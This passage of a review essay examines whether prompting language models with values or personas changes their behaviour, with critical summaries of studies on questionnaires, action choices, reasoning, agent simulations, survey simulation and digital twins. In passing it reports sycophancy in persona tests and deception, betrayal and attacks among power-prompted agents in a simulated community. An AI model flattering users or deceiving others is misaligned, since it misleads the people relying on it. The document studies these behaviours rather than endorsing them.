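Llama-3-8B failed on prosocialness, scoring −4.1, while the other six models scored between 35.9 and 60.4. Its score for everyday behaviour was above average at 74.4, so it did not ignore value prompts in general. One possible reason for the failure is that its answers described helpful behaviour whatever value the prompt named, which would leave little variation for values to explain. Yehudai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models lean towards prosocial values even when told to behave otherwise, but they do not test this explanation.

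Uniform weights did slightly better than human-informed ones, with an overall average of 61.1. The whole advantage came from the charity game and the prosocialness scale, and more than half of the gain in the charity game came from one model, Mixtral, which rose from 59.6 to 75.4. Human-informed weights therefore brought no benefit here, but the result does not show that uniform weights are better in general.

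Most of the five instruments rely on self-reports. The everyday behaviour questionnaire covers the past year, which a language model has not lived through, so the model's answers can only describe what the imagined person would probably have done. The questionnaire's 85 actions are also sorted into 19 groups, one for each of Schwartz's refined values, so a high score may partly mean that the model recognised the same values in a second questionnaire. The nine donation causes do not correspond one-to-one with values, and agreement on them was much lower.

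The charity game produced the highest average but has by far the smallest human sample. With 46 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.01 to 0.54. Such random error would lower a model's score more often than raise it, so it cannot easily explain the high average. But all seven models are compared with the same 46 students, so a second sample could move all their scores together. The charity game and the prosocialness scale both concern generosity, yet they produced the highest and lowest averages, which suggests that the choice of instrument and sample matters a great deal.

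Nearly every score in the paper is marked as statistically significant, but these marks come from the same resampling test that was too easy to pass when applied to the maps. An average agreement of only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between the 100 resamples, would give a *t*-statistic of 0.05/(0.10/√100) = 5, which is highly significant. The test also treats the human correlations as exact, even those from the 46 students.

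A further limitation is that Yehudai and colleagues gave the models the value and behaviour questionnaires separately. The two sets of answers they pair as one simulated respondent share a prompt but not a conversation, so any correlation between values and behaviour has to come from differences between prompts. The results show that a power prompt changes answers to both questionnaires in related ways, but not that, among runs with the same prompt, the one that rates power highest is also the least generous.

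### Choosing between actions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, replaced self-reports with concrete decisions. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people describe problems with work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers arranged these 20 actions into five questions with four options each, so the full dataset, VALACT-15K, has 15,000 questions.

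In one post, a separated parent objects to the father's plan to take their three-year-old to his new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The parent could insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, concentrate on the child's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions. Two experts tried to pick the action that expressed a given value in 50 of the questions, and were right 91.3% of the time on average.

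In the first experiment, which used no value prompts, ten models (five American and five Chinese) completed the PVQ and then chose actions. Of 55 people recruited in the United States, 47 passed the attention checks and did the same with a smaller set of questions. Huang and colleagues correlated the importance of the ten values in the questionnaire with how often respondents chose the corresponding actions. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

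The gap between 0.32 and 0.41 means little, because each figure compares average profiles over only ten values. People's choices were also noisy. They gave the same answer 69.4% of the time when a question appeared twice in the same session. Both 0.32 and 0.41 are well below the median of 0.73 that Chetvergov and colleagues found between models' ratings and choices, but in that study the models rated and chose between responses to the same situations. The PVQ asks about life in general, while VALACT-15K asks about a particular family or employer.

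A second result helps explain the weak match. The models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices, and the choices of almost any two models correlated at the same level, but correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some kinds of action evidently appealed to nearly every model and to people on average. For example, proposing a calm conversation is good advice in many disputes, while asserting authority seldom is, even for someone who cares about authority. How often a respondent picks the "power" option therefore depends on how sensible those options are as well as on how much the respondent values power.

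The second experiment did tell models which value to follow, in two ways. In the selection version, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 picked the action that best reflected a named value. In the adoption version, they answered as a person who strongly holds that value. Both versions gave the value's definition and examples from the PVQ, so the prompts contained more information than those of Yehudai and colleagues. Accuracy averaged 88.7% in the selection version, compared with 25% for guessing. It fell by up to 6.6% in the adoption version, for Gemini on achievement. Gemini also had the largest average fall, at 3.9%.

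Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but it is more striking that the models usually made the choice that matched the persona, even after accuracy fell. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect more realistic role-play. Only the action that another model wrote for the named value counts as correct, but a real person who prizes achievement might sometimes pick a different action for good reasons.

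The paper also reports larger falls in accuracy, of up to 10%, on questions that a model had answered correctly in the selection version. This figure overstates the difference between the versions because it leaves out questions that the model got right only when role-playing. Suppose a model answers 89 of 100 questions correctly when selecting. When role-playing, it gets eight of those wrong but four others right, for a total of 85. Its overall accuracy falls by four points, but its accuracy on the original 89 questions falls by 9%.

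### Personas that change self-descriptions only

The most direct evidence against assuming that questionnaire results carry over to behaviour comes from *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), which tested personality traits rather than values in 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. Without a persona, only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, which is close to chance. Larger models did somewhat better, and Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases.

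The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona and, in a separate experiment, a self-controlled one. They measured agreeable behaviour by testing for sycophancy. A model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and could keep its answer or adopt the user's. To measure self-control, they used a gambling task in which a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty.

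Han and colleagues measured the effect of a persona by testing how well a model's answers predicted whether it had one. In their logistic regressions, a rise of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by *e*^β, where β is the regression coefficient. For self-reported agreeableness, β ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 across three styles of prompt, which multiplies the odds by roughly 37 to 81. For sycophancy, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, which multiplies them by at most 1.4. Risk-taking did not reliably predict the self-controlled persona with any style of prompt.

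So a persona can greatly change how a model describes itself and leave its behaviour almost unchanged. How far this applies to value prompts is uncertain. A value-prompted model has a clear basis for choosing between the options in VALACT-15K, because a value names a goal and the options serve different goals. "Agreeable" describes a manner, and an agreeable person can politely stick to their opinion about a moral dilemma. Han and colleagues also chose sycophancy and risk-taking for the persona experiments because these tasks had shown the most counterintuitive results without personas, so they may be unusually hard cases. Han and colleagues suggest repeating the work with Schwartz's values and with reasoning models.

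### Reasoning before the answer

If the problem is that models fail to apply a value to the situation, asking them to reason before replying might help. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested this on models' own stated values, without personas. They wrote 4,941 requests for advice that did not mention values. For each request, they first asked a model whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values. The model then wrote a reply, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and they used another model to judge which values the reply promoted.

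The table shows how well the replies matched the stated values in 500 of the scenarios. The measure is macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the three labels and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reasoning first | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

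Reasoning weakened the match in three models and improved it in Gemini. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation but then left them out of its reply. It kept security and universalism more often. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training for safe and socially acceptable answers filters out the more self-interested values at the last stage.

They also tried to repair the mismatch by having a second system check GPT-4o's final replies against its stated values and rewrite them, which raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. The final test favours the repair system because both used the same judging method, but human raters also preferred the rewritten replies in about two thirds of comparisons, excluding ties.

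One weakness of the measure is that it treats a value missing from the reply as neutral, so advice that serves a value without expressing it counts as a mismatch. The experiment also doesn't show whether reasoning would weaken a value prompt, since a persona devoted to power gives the model a reason to keep power in its final answer. Researchers who let value-prompted models reason should therefore compare the results with immediate answers rather than assume that reasoning makes the portrayal more faithful.

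### A community of value-prompted agents

In the studies discussed so far, a model's choice has no effect on what happens next. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated community called CIVA, where the effects of choices accumulate. It starts with 25 residents, each an agent run by GPT-4o. Every day they talk and choose one of three factories to work in. They may also give resources to one another, attack one another or support new residents. Each resident uses about one unit of resources a day and dies when it has none left.

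A factory with *n* workers and capacity *C* produces

*R* = *C* / (1 + *e*^(−0.3(*n* − 6)))

and divides the output equally among them. A factory with few workers is inefficient, and a crowded one pays each worker little. The three capacities add up to 25 units, and output is always below capacity, so the factories can never fully support all 25 residents. The residents start with enough for about a week. A successful attack eliminates the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

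Each value has two prompts of two or three sentences, one emphasising the value and the other rejecting it. The version without benevolence, for example, includes the words "You act with indifference toward others' needs", so "without" means opposing the value rather than leaving it out of the prompt. Some prompt sentences come close to describing the behaviour that the researchers later counted. Each resident receives its value prompt again at every decision.

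Before running the community, Zhang and colleagues used two questionnaires to check their control over values in three models. The target values moved as intended. For example, GPT-4o's average PVQ rating for power was 3.2 without a prompt, 6.0 with the power prompt and 1.1 with the opposite prompt. These shifts are 0.56 and 0.42 of the scale's five-point range. Averaged over all values, the shifts were between 0.38 and 0.49.

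The second check asked whether the other values moved as Schwartz's theory predicts:

consistency = (compatible values that moved with the target + opposing values that moved against it) / (all compatible and opposing values)

The scores lay between 0.47 and 0.51. Zhang and colleagues call this high, but values that moved up or down at random would score about 0.5. The measure is crude because it counts a tiny shift the same as a large one. It also uses raw ratings, so if a prompt raised every rating, the opposing values would be counted as moving the wrong way. The low scores therefore do not refute the orderly maps in the two central studies. But they give no evidence that the CIVA residents had coherent value profiles, so it is safer to read the results below as effects of particular instructions.

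Those effects were large. The table includes a safety margin, the gap between the population size at which the community tends to settle and the lower size below which it tends to die out. The margin was 19.0 residents without value prompts. For the other margins, about half the residents received a prompt that rejected the value.

| Value | When prompts emphasise it | When prompts reject it |
|---|---|---|
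| Benevolence | Larger and more stable population, with slightly lower output per resident | Rapid collapse if all residents reject it; margin of 5.4 |
| Tradition | Slower growth, but more cooperation and more equal holdings | Early boom; margin of 21.4 |
| Power | Lasting fall in population, more betrayal and deception, higher output per resident | Less betrayal and deception, but a margin of only 11.2 |

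The results for power show that a prompt against a value does not simply reverse the effect of a prompt for it. Communities that sought power suffered from attacks and broken alliances. Those that rejected it enforced equality so firmly that residents had little incentive to expand, and the population still declined. Tradition had a less intuitive effect. Residents cooperated within existing groups but were slow to accept newcomers, so a more harmonious community was also smaller.

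Zhang and colleagues ran each of the main conditions only three times, so their reports of "tipping points", where a slightly larger share of value-prompted residents suddenly changes the outcome, need many more runs to be convincing. The main text puts the tipping point for rejecting benevolence at about 25% of residents, while the appendix describes abrupt changes for benevolence at about 50%. The broad pattern is better supported, because a second model, Mistral Medium, produced similar trends and the benevolence result held in a community of 100. GPT-5 counted the betrayals and deceptions from the logs, and the researchers found no errors in the 30 excerpts they checked.

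### Steering agents that do practical tasks

CIVA places agents in an invented economy. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simulated workplaces and services, with 394 software environments and 4,335 tasks. In each task, two legitimate values conflict, but the instructions do not point this out. A judge model reads everything the agent did and scores how far its actions served each value. The tasks draw on 28 theories of values and personality, including Schwartz's.

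Without steering, the 14 models in the study behaved fairly similarly, but their priorities differed from what questionnaires would suggest. On the tasks for Schwartz's values, security, self-direction and universalism scored highest, at between 6.5 and 6.9. Benevolence scored only 5.2, although it was one of the three values that the models in Huang and colleagues' study rated highest on the PVQ. Dong and colleagues compared multiple-choice and agent versions of the same items and found that a single model, such as GPT-5.4, had different priorities in each.

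An agent's values also depended on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The study ran three models in four harnesses, and in 74% of comparisons the same model's score for a value varied by more than one point. Conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple harness called ReAct and second in OpenClaw.

For the steering test, Dong and colleagues chose a target ranking of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that was as far as possible from each model's usual one. They conveyed it either in a prompt or as a skill, a package of instructions built into the harness. On average, 1.3 foundations ended up in their target positions with the prompt and 3.7 with the skill. A random ranking would average one, so the prompt seems barely to have worked.

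Scoring only exact places is harsh. In GPT-5.4, the prompt moved care from fifth to second but earned no credit, because the target was first. Results also varied widely between the three models. The published figures imply that the prompt and the skill each placed three foundations correctly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The skill's advantage therefore came entirely from GPT-5.4, where it matched the full target ranking and the prompt placed no foundations correctly, and from Kimi K2.5, where it placed three correctly and the prompt placed one.

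The comparison also favours skills because Dong and colleagues tested prompts only in the simple harness, but tested skills in three others and counted the best result for each model. Some of the difference may come from the harness or from picking the best of three. A skill also consists of written instructions, so the finding is more about how an agent receives a description of values than about whether such descriptions can work.

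### Why a prompt can succeed in one test and fail in another

A simple model of choice shows how these results can all hold. Suppose each option *i* has a general appeal *a*ᵢ, which reflects the situation and the model's training, and serves the prompted value to a degree *s*ᵢ. If *b* is the weight that the prompt gives to that value, the probability of choosing option *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *e*^(*a*ᵢ + *b* *s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*a*ⱼ + *b* *s*ⱼ)

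The prompt then multiplies the odds of one option against another by *e*^(*b*(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)), whatever their general appeal. Suppose it multiplies the odds by four:

| Probability without the prompt | Probability with the prompt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% |

The same prompt moves one choice by 30 percentage points and another by four. *S*_B compares answers between prompts, so it can detect orderly shifts even when every persona has the same favourite option. The correlation of 0.32 in VALACT-15K compares the average popularity of different kinds of action without a value prompt, which depends mainly on *a*. A model can therefore score well on *S*_B and poorly on the VALACT-15K correlation.

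The size of *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ explains other differences. In VALACT-15K, each option expresses a different value, so a value prompt gives the model a strong reason to prefer one of them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' dilemmas, such as the dam that would destroy wetlands, also set values against each other, and their personas changed the advice substantially. An agreeable persona gives the model no comparably clear reason to change its answer to a moral dilemma, and training may also have given consistent answers a high general appeal. Either of these would leave sycophancy almost unchanged.

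In agent tasks, a new harness can change the appeal of the available actions, so a prompt that is strong enough in one harness may be too weak in another. Getting a complete ranking right is also harder than raising a single value, because several values need the right weight at once. In CIVA, by contrast, small changes add up. If 25 residents each have a 1% chance of attacking on a given day, there will be about 12 attacks in 50 days, ignoring deaths. At 3%, there will be about 37. Each successful attack permanently removes a resident.

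The formula is only an illustration, but researchers could test it. They would first record how often a model chooses each action without a value prompt, then add value prompts to tasks in which the actions differ slightly or greatly in how well they serve the value. In each run, the model should also complete the PVQ, before the tasks in half the runs and after them in the rest. This would show whether a simulated person's ratings predict their choices among runs with the same prompt. Yehudai and colleagues could not test this because they gave the questionnaire separately.

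## Short value descriptions compared with richer personas

A prompt that names one value leaves out almost everything else about a person. Researchers have therefore given models more detailed descriptions, from a line of demographics to the transcript of a two-hour interview. They often call these descriptions richer, but "richer" can mean more text, more facts about a real person, or more relevance to the question.

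Most of the descriptions that researchers have tried differ in at least two of three respects: their length, whether they state facts about a real person, and how much they help predict that person's answers. An invented life story makes a description longer without adding such facts. A respondent's age and region are facts, but they are rarely enough to predict whether that person would lend money to a cousin. A short note that someone values independence over pleasing others may be enough to predict their answer to a question about leaving the family business.

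| Description given to the model | Typical length | Facts about a real person | Selected to fit the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-value prompt | Two sentences | None | No |
| Invented biography | A few sentences | None | No |
| Demographics | One line | A few | No |
| Full value profile | Nineteen values with definitions | Nineteen scores | No |
| Most relevant values | Two to four values with definitions | Two to four scores | Yes |
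| Survey answers | Ten to 500 answers | One per answer | Sometimes |
| Interview transcript | Several thousand words | Many | No |

### Demographics and invented biographies

Rozen and colleagues got less human-like value maps from demographic prompts than from the Value Anchor. Their demographic personas were random combinations, so the experiment could not show whether a model attributes the right values to each group. Han, Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in *Value Portrait* (2025). They asked 681 people how closely various replies to everyday questions matched their own thoughts, and kept the replies whose ratings correlated with the raters' PVQ scores. GPT-4o then rated the same replies as a man, a woman, a left-wing person and so on. The researchers compared the resulting value scores with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

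| Difference in average score | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, men minus women | +0.51 | ±0.02 |
| Tradition, men minus women | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| Self-direction, men minus women | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.74 | +0.03 |
| Stimulation, left minus right | +0.39 | +0.07 |

The two columns come from different instruments, so their points may not be equivalent, and the true exaggeration could be smaller than it looks. But a difference in scale cannot explain why GPT-4o made men more traditional than women when the survey found the opposite. The model also missed real age differences. Among people, conformity, tradition and security rise steadily with age, while achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction fall. GPT-4o's scores barely changed with age or followed no consistent trend.

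An obvious remedy for stereotypes is to replace the bare attribute with a variety of individuals. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tried this on five sets of American survey data. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to predict how a group, such as people aged 30 to 49, would answer each question. Thirty copies of the model, each with its own persona, estimated the percentage choosing each option, and the researchers averaged the estimates. If *S*(*x*) is the predicted share for option *x* and *U*(*x*) the real share, the error is

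TVD = ½ Σₓ |*S*(*x*) − *U*(*x*)|

This is the total variation distance, the smallest share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real ones. The averages below weight the five surveys equally.

| Description | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.216 |
| One demographic attribute, such as "You are male" | 0.197 |
| Biographies invented by the model for the group | 0.206 |
| Personas based on real people's shopping histories | 0.206 |
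| Personas based on real people's film reviews | 0.212 |

The invented biographies did worse than the single attribute in four of the five surveys. Real shopping histories did no better than the invented biographies, so facts about real people don't help much when those facts have little to do with the question. Lee and colleagues ran most of these conditions only once, so a difference of 0.01 between two rows could easily be due to chance.

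Some of the real personas were also put in the wrong group. The model had to guess each shopper's or reviewer's demographics from the record, so a woman's purchases might stand in for a man's. The researchers could correct such mistakes for personas based on other surveys, where they knew the respondents' true demographics. The correction raised the number of comparisons in which these personas beat the single attribute from one to six out of twelve.

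### All nineteen values or the two that matter

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, come closest to testing relevance separately from the number of facts. They collected PVQ answers from 959 Americans and selected 152 real value profiles. For each of the nineteen values, they chose eight profiles that put it first and differed from one another as much as possible. Because each value has the same number of profiles, people who put power first are far more common in the test than in the population.

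They then had language models write 1,501 dilemmas, covering 132 pairs of values from different higher-order groups. In one, someone must decide whether to accept a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, which would mean leaving a sister with newborn twins and three older neighbours who rely on them for medicine deliveries. Each dilemma ends with an open question, and the model must recommend one course of action in two to four sentences. They used most of the dilemmas to develop methods that alter the model itself. The final test used 132 new ones, one per pair, which gives 152 × 132 = 20,064 answers for each type of personal prompt.

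To find the relevant values, a classifier gives each value *v* a relevance *r*ᵥ of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the dilemma. Multiplying this by the value's centred importance to the user, *u*ᵥ, gives

*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ*r*ᵥ

The two values with the highest *s*ᵥ go into the prompt as things the person strongly values. The prompt also names up to two relevant values that the user rates below their own average, and tells the model to put the first pair ahead of them. With invented scores, the residency dilemma might look like this:

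| Value | Importance | Relevance | Product | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power–resources | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Left out |
| Achievement | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 | Emphasised |
| Self-direction–action | 1.1 | 1 | 1.10 | Emphasised |
| Benevolence–caring | −0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | Played down |
| Security–societal | −0.8 | 0 | 0.00 | Left out |

Power–resources matters most to this user but is not selected because the dilemma is mainly about other things. In the paper's example, which involves a similar user, a model given only the user's demographics advised against leaving for the residency. Given either the full value profile or the selected values, it recommended going.

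GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
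| All nineteen values, sorted by priority | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Two relevant values, plus those to play down | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |

Demographics added essentially nothing. The full value profile helped all three models, and the much shorter selection of values helped them more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that choosing the relevant values matters more than the amount of user information a model receives.

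An ablation in Value-Prompting complicates this conclusion. Without the values to play down, Llama's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 (on half as many answers as in the main test), level with the 0.292 for the full profile. Two relevant values alone therefore did as well as all nineteen, and the extra gain came from telling the model what the user would give up. The full profile also marked some values as low priority, but it included no instruction to rank one set above another. Testing the full profile with that instruction would show whether selecting a few values has any advantage besides brevity.

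The scoring also favours the selected values, because the same classifier picks the values for the prompt and the values that count towards the correlation. Human readers noticed a much smaller effect. In a separate study, 51 people rated the values expressed in 510 answers, half written without information about a user and half with the selected values. Ratings of the two emphasised values rose by 0.19 on the six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 (*p* = 0.031; the averages are rounded). Ratings of other relevant values rose by only 0.01. Those ratings should have fallen if the instruction to play some values down had a visible effect, but the published averages do not separate played-down values from the rest.

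None of the users said what they would do in the dilemmas, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they were not trying to predict users' choices. The study's scores measure whether advice reflects a person's priorities rather than whether the model imitates the person. The most useful lesson for value-prompting is about wording, since the prompts in both central studies state what a person values but leave the model to infer what that person would give up.

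### Answers as examples

A model can also work out someone's values from a list of their answers. Yehudai and colleagues gave models completed PVQs, which did worse on average than the ordinary value prompt. In the full results, a score of 100 means that a model's links between values and behaviour matched human ones perfectly.

| Model | Value prompt | Completed questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
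| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 | 55.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 18.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Average | 59.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 |

A value-prompted model filled in these questionnaires, so the 40 answers in each derive from the two sentences of the original prompt and contain no facts about any person. The experiment therefore tests a longer, less direct way of conveying much the same information. Mixtral, Llama-3-70B and the two GPT-OSS models gained 2 to 3 points when given both the prompt and the questionnaire, while the other three models lost 6 to 15 points.

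Yehudai and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of such implicit information. Qwen3-235B is an exception, because it had the best average of the seven models in the main behaviour results but the worst score in this test with the questionnaire alone. Its scores with the ordinary value prompt are also inconsistent, at 68.0 in the main results and 56.4 in this test, and the paper does not explain the difference. The same gap appears with uniform population weights (69.0 against 57.4). Five of the other models differ by less than one point between the two sets of results, and Llama-3-8B scores about five points higher in this test.

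Something may therefore have gone wrong in Qwen3's runs for this comparison, which would make its scores with the questionnaire doubtful too. Without Qwen3, the averages are 59.5 for the value prompt, 45.6 for the questionnaire and 58.0 for both. The order is unchanged, but adding the questionnaire to the value prompt then lowers the average by only 1.5 points.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with personas built from real people's survey answers in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, which also proposed the mean-preserving calibration described earlier. They used the ten World Values Survey items that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map reflects a different theory from Schwartz's and has two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression.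 A language model turned each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and each persona consisted of one respondent's ten sentences. Twelve models then answered 35 other questions as people from ten countries or territories, including Moldova, Ghana, Japan and the United Kingdom.

The value sentences predicted average national answers better than either demographic descriptions, such as age, gender and education, or the same respondents' raw answers supplied as examples. The advantage over simpler prompts was largest for places such as Ghana, which models tend to represent poorly. Adding the person's nationality greatly improved predictions from the demographic descriptions and raw answers but made little difference to those from the value sentences, which suggests that the sentences already contained much of the information that nationality provides.

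Their wording experiments are relevant to any short value description. The best sentences came from instructions to limit unwanted associations, so that opposition to homosexuality, for example, would not turn the persona into an all-round conservative. Errors rose without these instructions. A two-sentence prompt about power could have the same problem if a model adds traits of a stock villain that aren't in the description.

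Part of the advantage over demographics may come from value items that are close in topic to the questions being predicted. For example, one value item concerns homosexuality, and one question asks whether divorce is ever justifiable. An answer to the first helps predict the second whether or not it reflects a deeper value.

Example answers can sometimes work well. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to predict the majority opinion in various countries. Showing it the country's majority answers to other questions raised its accuracy to 71.2%, roughly eight points higher than when they only named the country. They also used an algorithm that needed no human data to choose answers that predicted one another well, and accuracy reached 71.7%. When they changed some of these answers so that the set was equally accurate but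 less coherent, the whole gain disappeared.

Raw answers may have done badly for Abels and colleagues partly because the answers were not coherent enough. Ten answers from one person, who may be devout, unpatriotic and in favour of abortion, probably fit together less well than a country's majority opinions. Incoherence cannot explain the failures with Yehudai and colleagues' questionnaires, which came from personas with a single strong priority and should have been fairly coherent. Some models evidently struggle to infer a person even from a coherent list of ratings.

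### Descriptions written from a person's past answers

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a separate step to infer a person's values. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of the person's past ratings, such as whether various comments were toxic, and wrote a short description of the values behind them. The researchers call this description a value profile, although it is prose rather than scores on Schwartz's values. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's remaining ratings from the description.

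They measured how useful each kind of information was by how much it improved the predictions. For each rating, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If *L*₀ is the average loss with no information about the person and *L*ᴿ the loss with description *R*, the usable information is

*I*(*R*) = *L*₀ − *L*ᴿ

Suppose the loss is 1.00 without information, 0.90 with the past ratings and 0.93 with the written account. The account then preserves 0.07/0.10, or 70%, of the usable information. In the study, written accounts preserved more than 70% on all four large datasets, which covered hate speech, toxicity, moral judgements and political opinions. This is a percentage of the improvement in loss, not of correct answers, and that improvement can be small.

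Demographics generally added little. Five of the six datasets recorded them, and the written accounts were more informative than demographics in four of those five. The exception was the dataset on American political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong predictor.

Sorensen and colleagues found past ratings more informative than written accounts, whereas Abels and colleagues found sentences more useful than raw answers. Training probably explains the difference. Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each kind of input, so one of them learned to use past ratings, while the models in Abels and colleagues' study had no such training. Raw answers contain more information, but a model without that training can use the information more easily when it is written as a description.

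In another experiment, they replaced each person's own account with the best-fitting of a few shared ones. With eight shared accounts, predictions of toxicity ratings and political opinions were about as good as with individual accounts. On hate speech and moral judgements, shared accounts kept much less of the information, though at least a fifth. One-value prompts also sort people into a few types, so they may work best where disagreements follow a few common patterns. They would probably do worse than these shared accounts, which the researchers chose for predicting the same kind of ratings.

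Lee and colleagues also found that past answers help when they come from the survey being predicted. They wrote personas using 20% to 80% of respondents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and predicted group answers to the remaining questions. Personas that also included true demographics beat the single attribute once they drew on 40% of the questions. At 80%, they had the lower error in all three runs (0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169).

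### Interviews and digital twins

The best-known attempt to simulate particular individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their life stories and views on society, for about two hours each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

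According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original 2024 version reported that interview-based agents were about 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, and demographic agents about 70%. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares more kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of General Social Survey answers that each method predicted correctly.

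| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The self-written paragraphs contained facts about background and personality, but they did no better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Survey answers did as well as interviews, so interviewing has no advantage when a survey covers similar topics. Combining survey answers with interviews did better still, because each contained information the other lacked.

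Interviews did not help with the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined, compared with 0.21 when participants repeated the games. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) offers an explanation in its subtitle, which says that interviews elicit traits, not decision policies. For example, someone can talk at length about being generous without revealing how much money they would give a stranger.

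Studies of "digital twins", simulations built from one person's records, show that high accuracy can easily mislead. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich individual data scored 0.748 on accuracy and twins with only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.37). Random answers scored 0.629. If the scores are rescaled so that random answers get 0 and perfect answers get 1, the two kinds of twin score 0.32 and 0.315.

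The funhouse study's results may differ from Park and colleagues' because the two studies used different questions. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers about politics, religion and family, topics their interviews and surveys covered at length. The funhouse study tested twins on outcomes unlike the data used to build them, so much of the data about each person may have been irrelevant.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives a related reason for caution about accuracy. Its tests included user texts of different lengths and even a person's true scores on the five broad personality traits, but in many set-ups the models stayed close to population averages. Such answers are seldom far wrong, because most people are near the average, but they fail for people who differ from it.

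Several studies try to organise personal data better instead of collecting more. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that reads the questions to be predicted, identifies factors the answers might depend on, and searches the person's earlier answers for evidence of those factors. This resembles how Poole and Jahanbakhsh select relevant values, but the system selects from 500 survey answers. Shortening the data gives mixed results. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites one study in which summaries of interviews predicted almost as well as the transcripts, and another in which a summary of survey answers did worse than the full set.

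### Choosing a description for the task

One-value prompts are a sensible choice for reproducing a pattern of correlations between values. This requires simulated people who differ in an orderly way, and ten short prompts can produce them without any personal data. Using completed questionnaires improved the links with behaviour only slightly in some models and made them worse in others.

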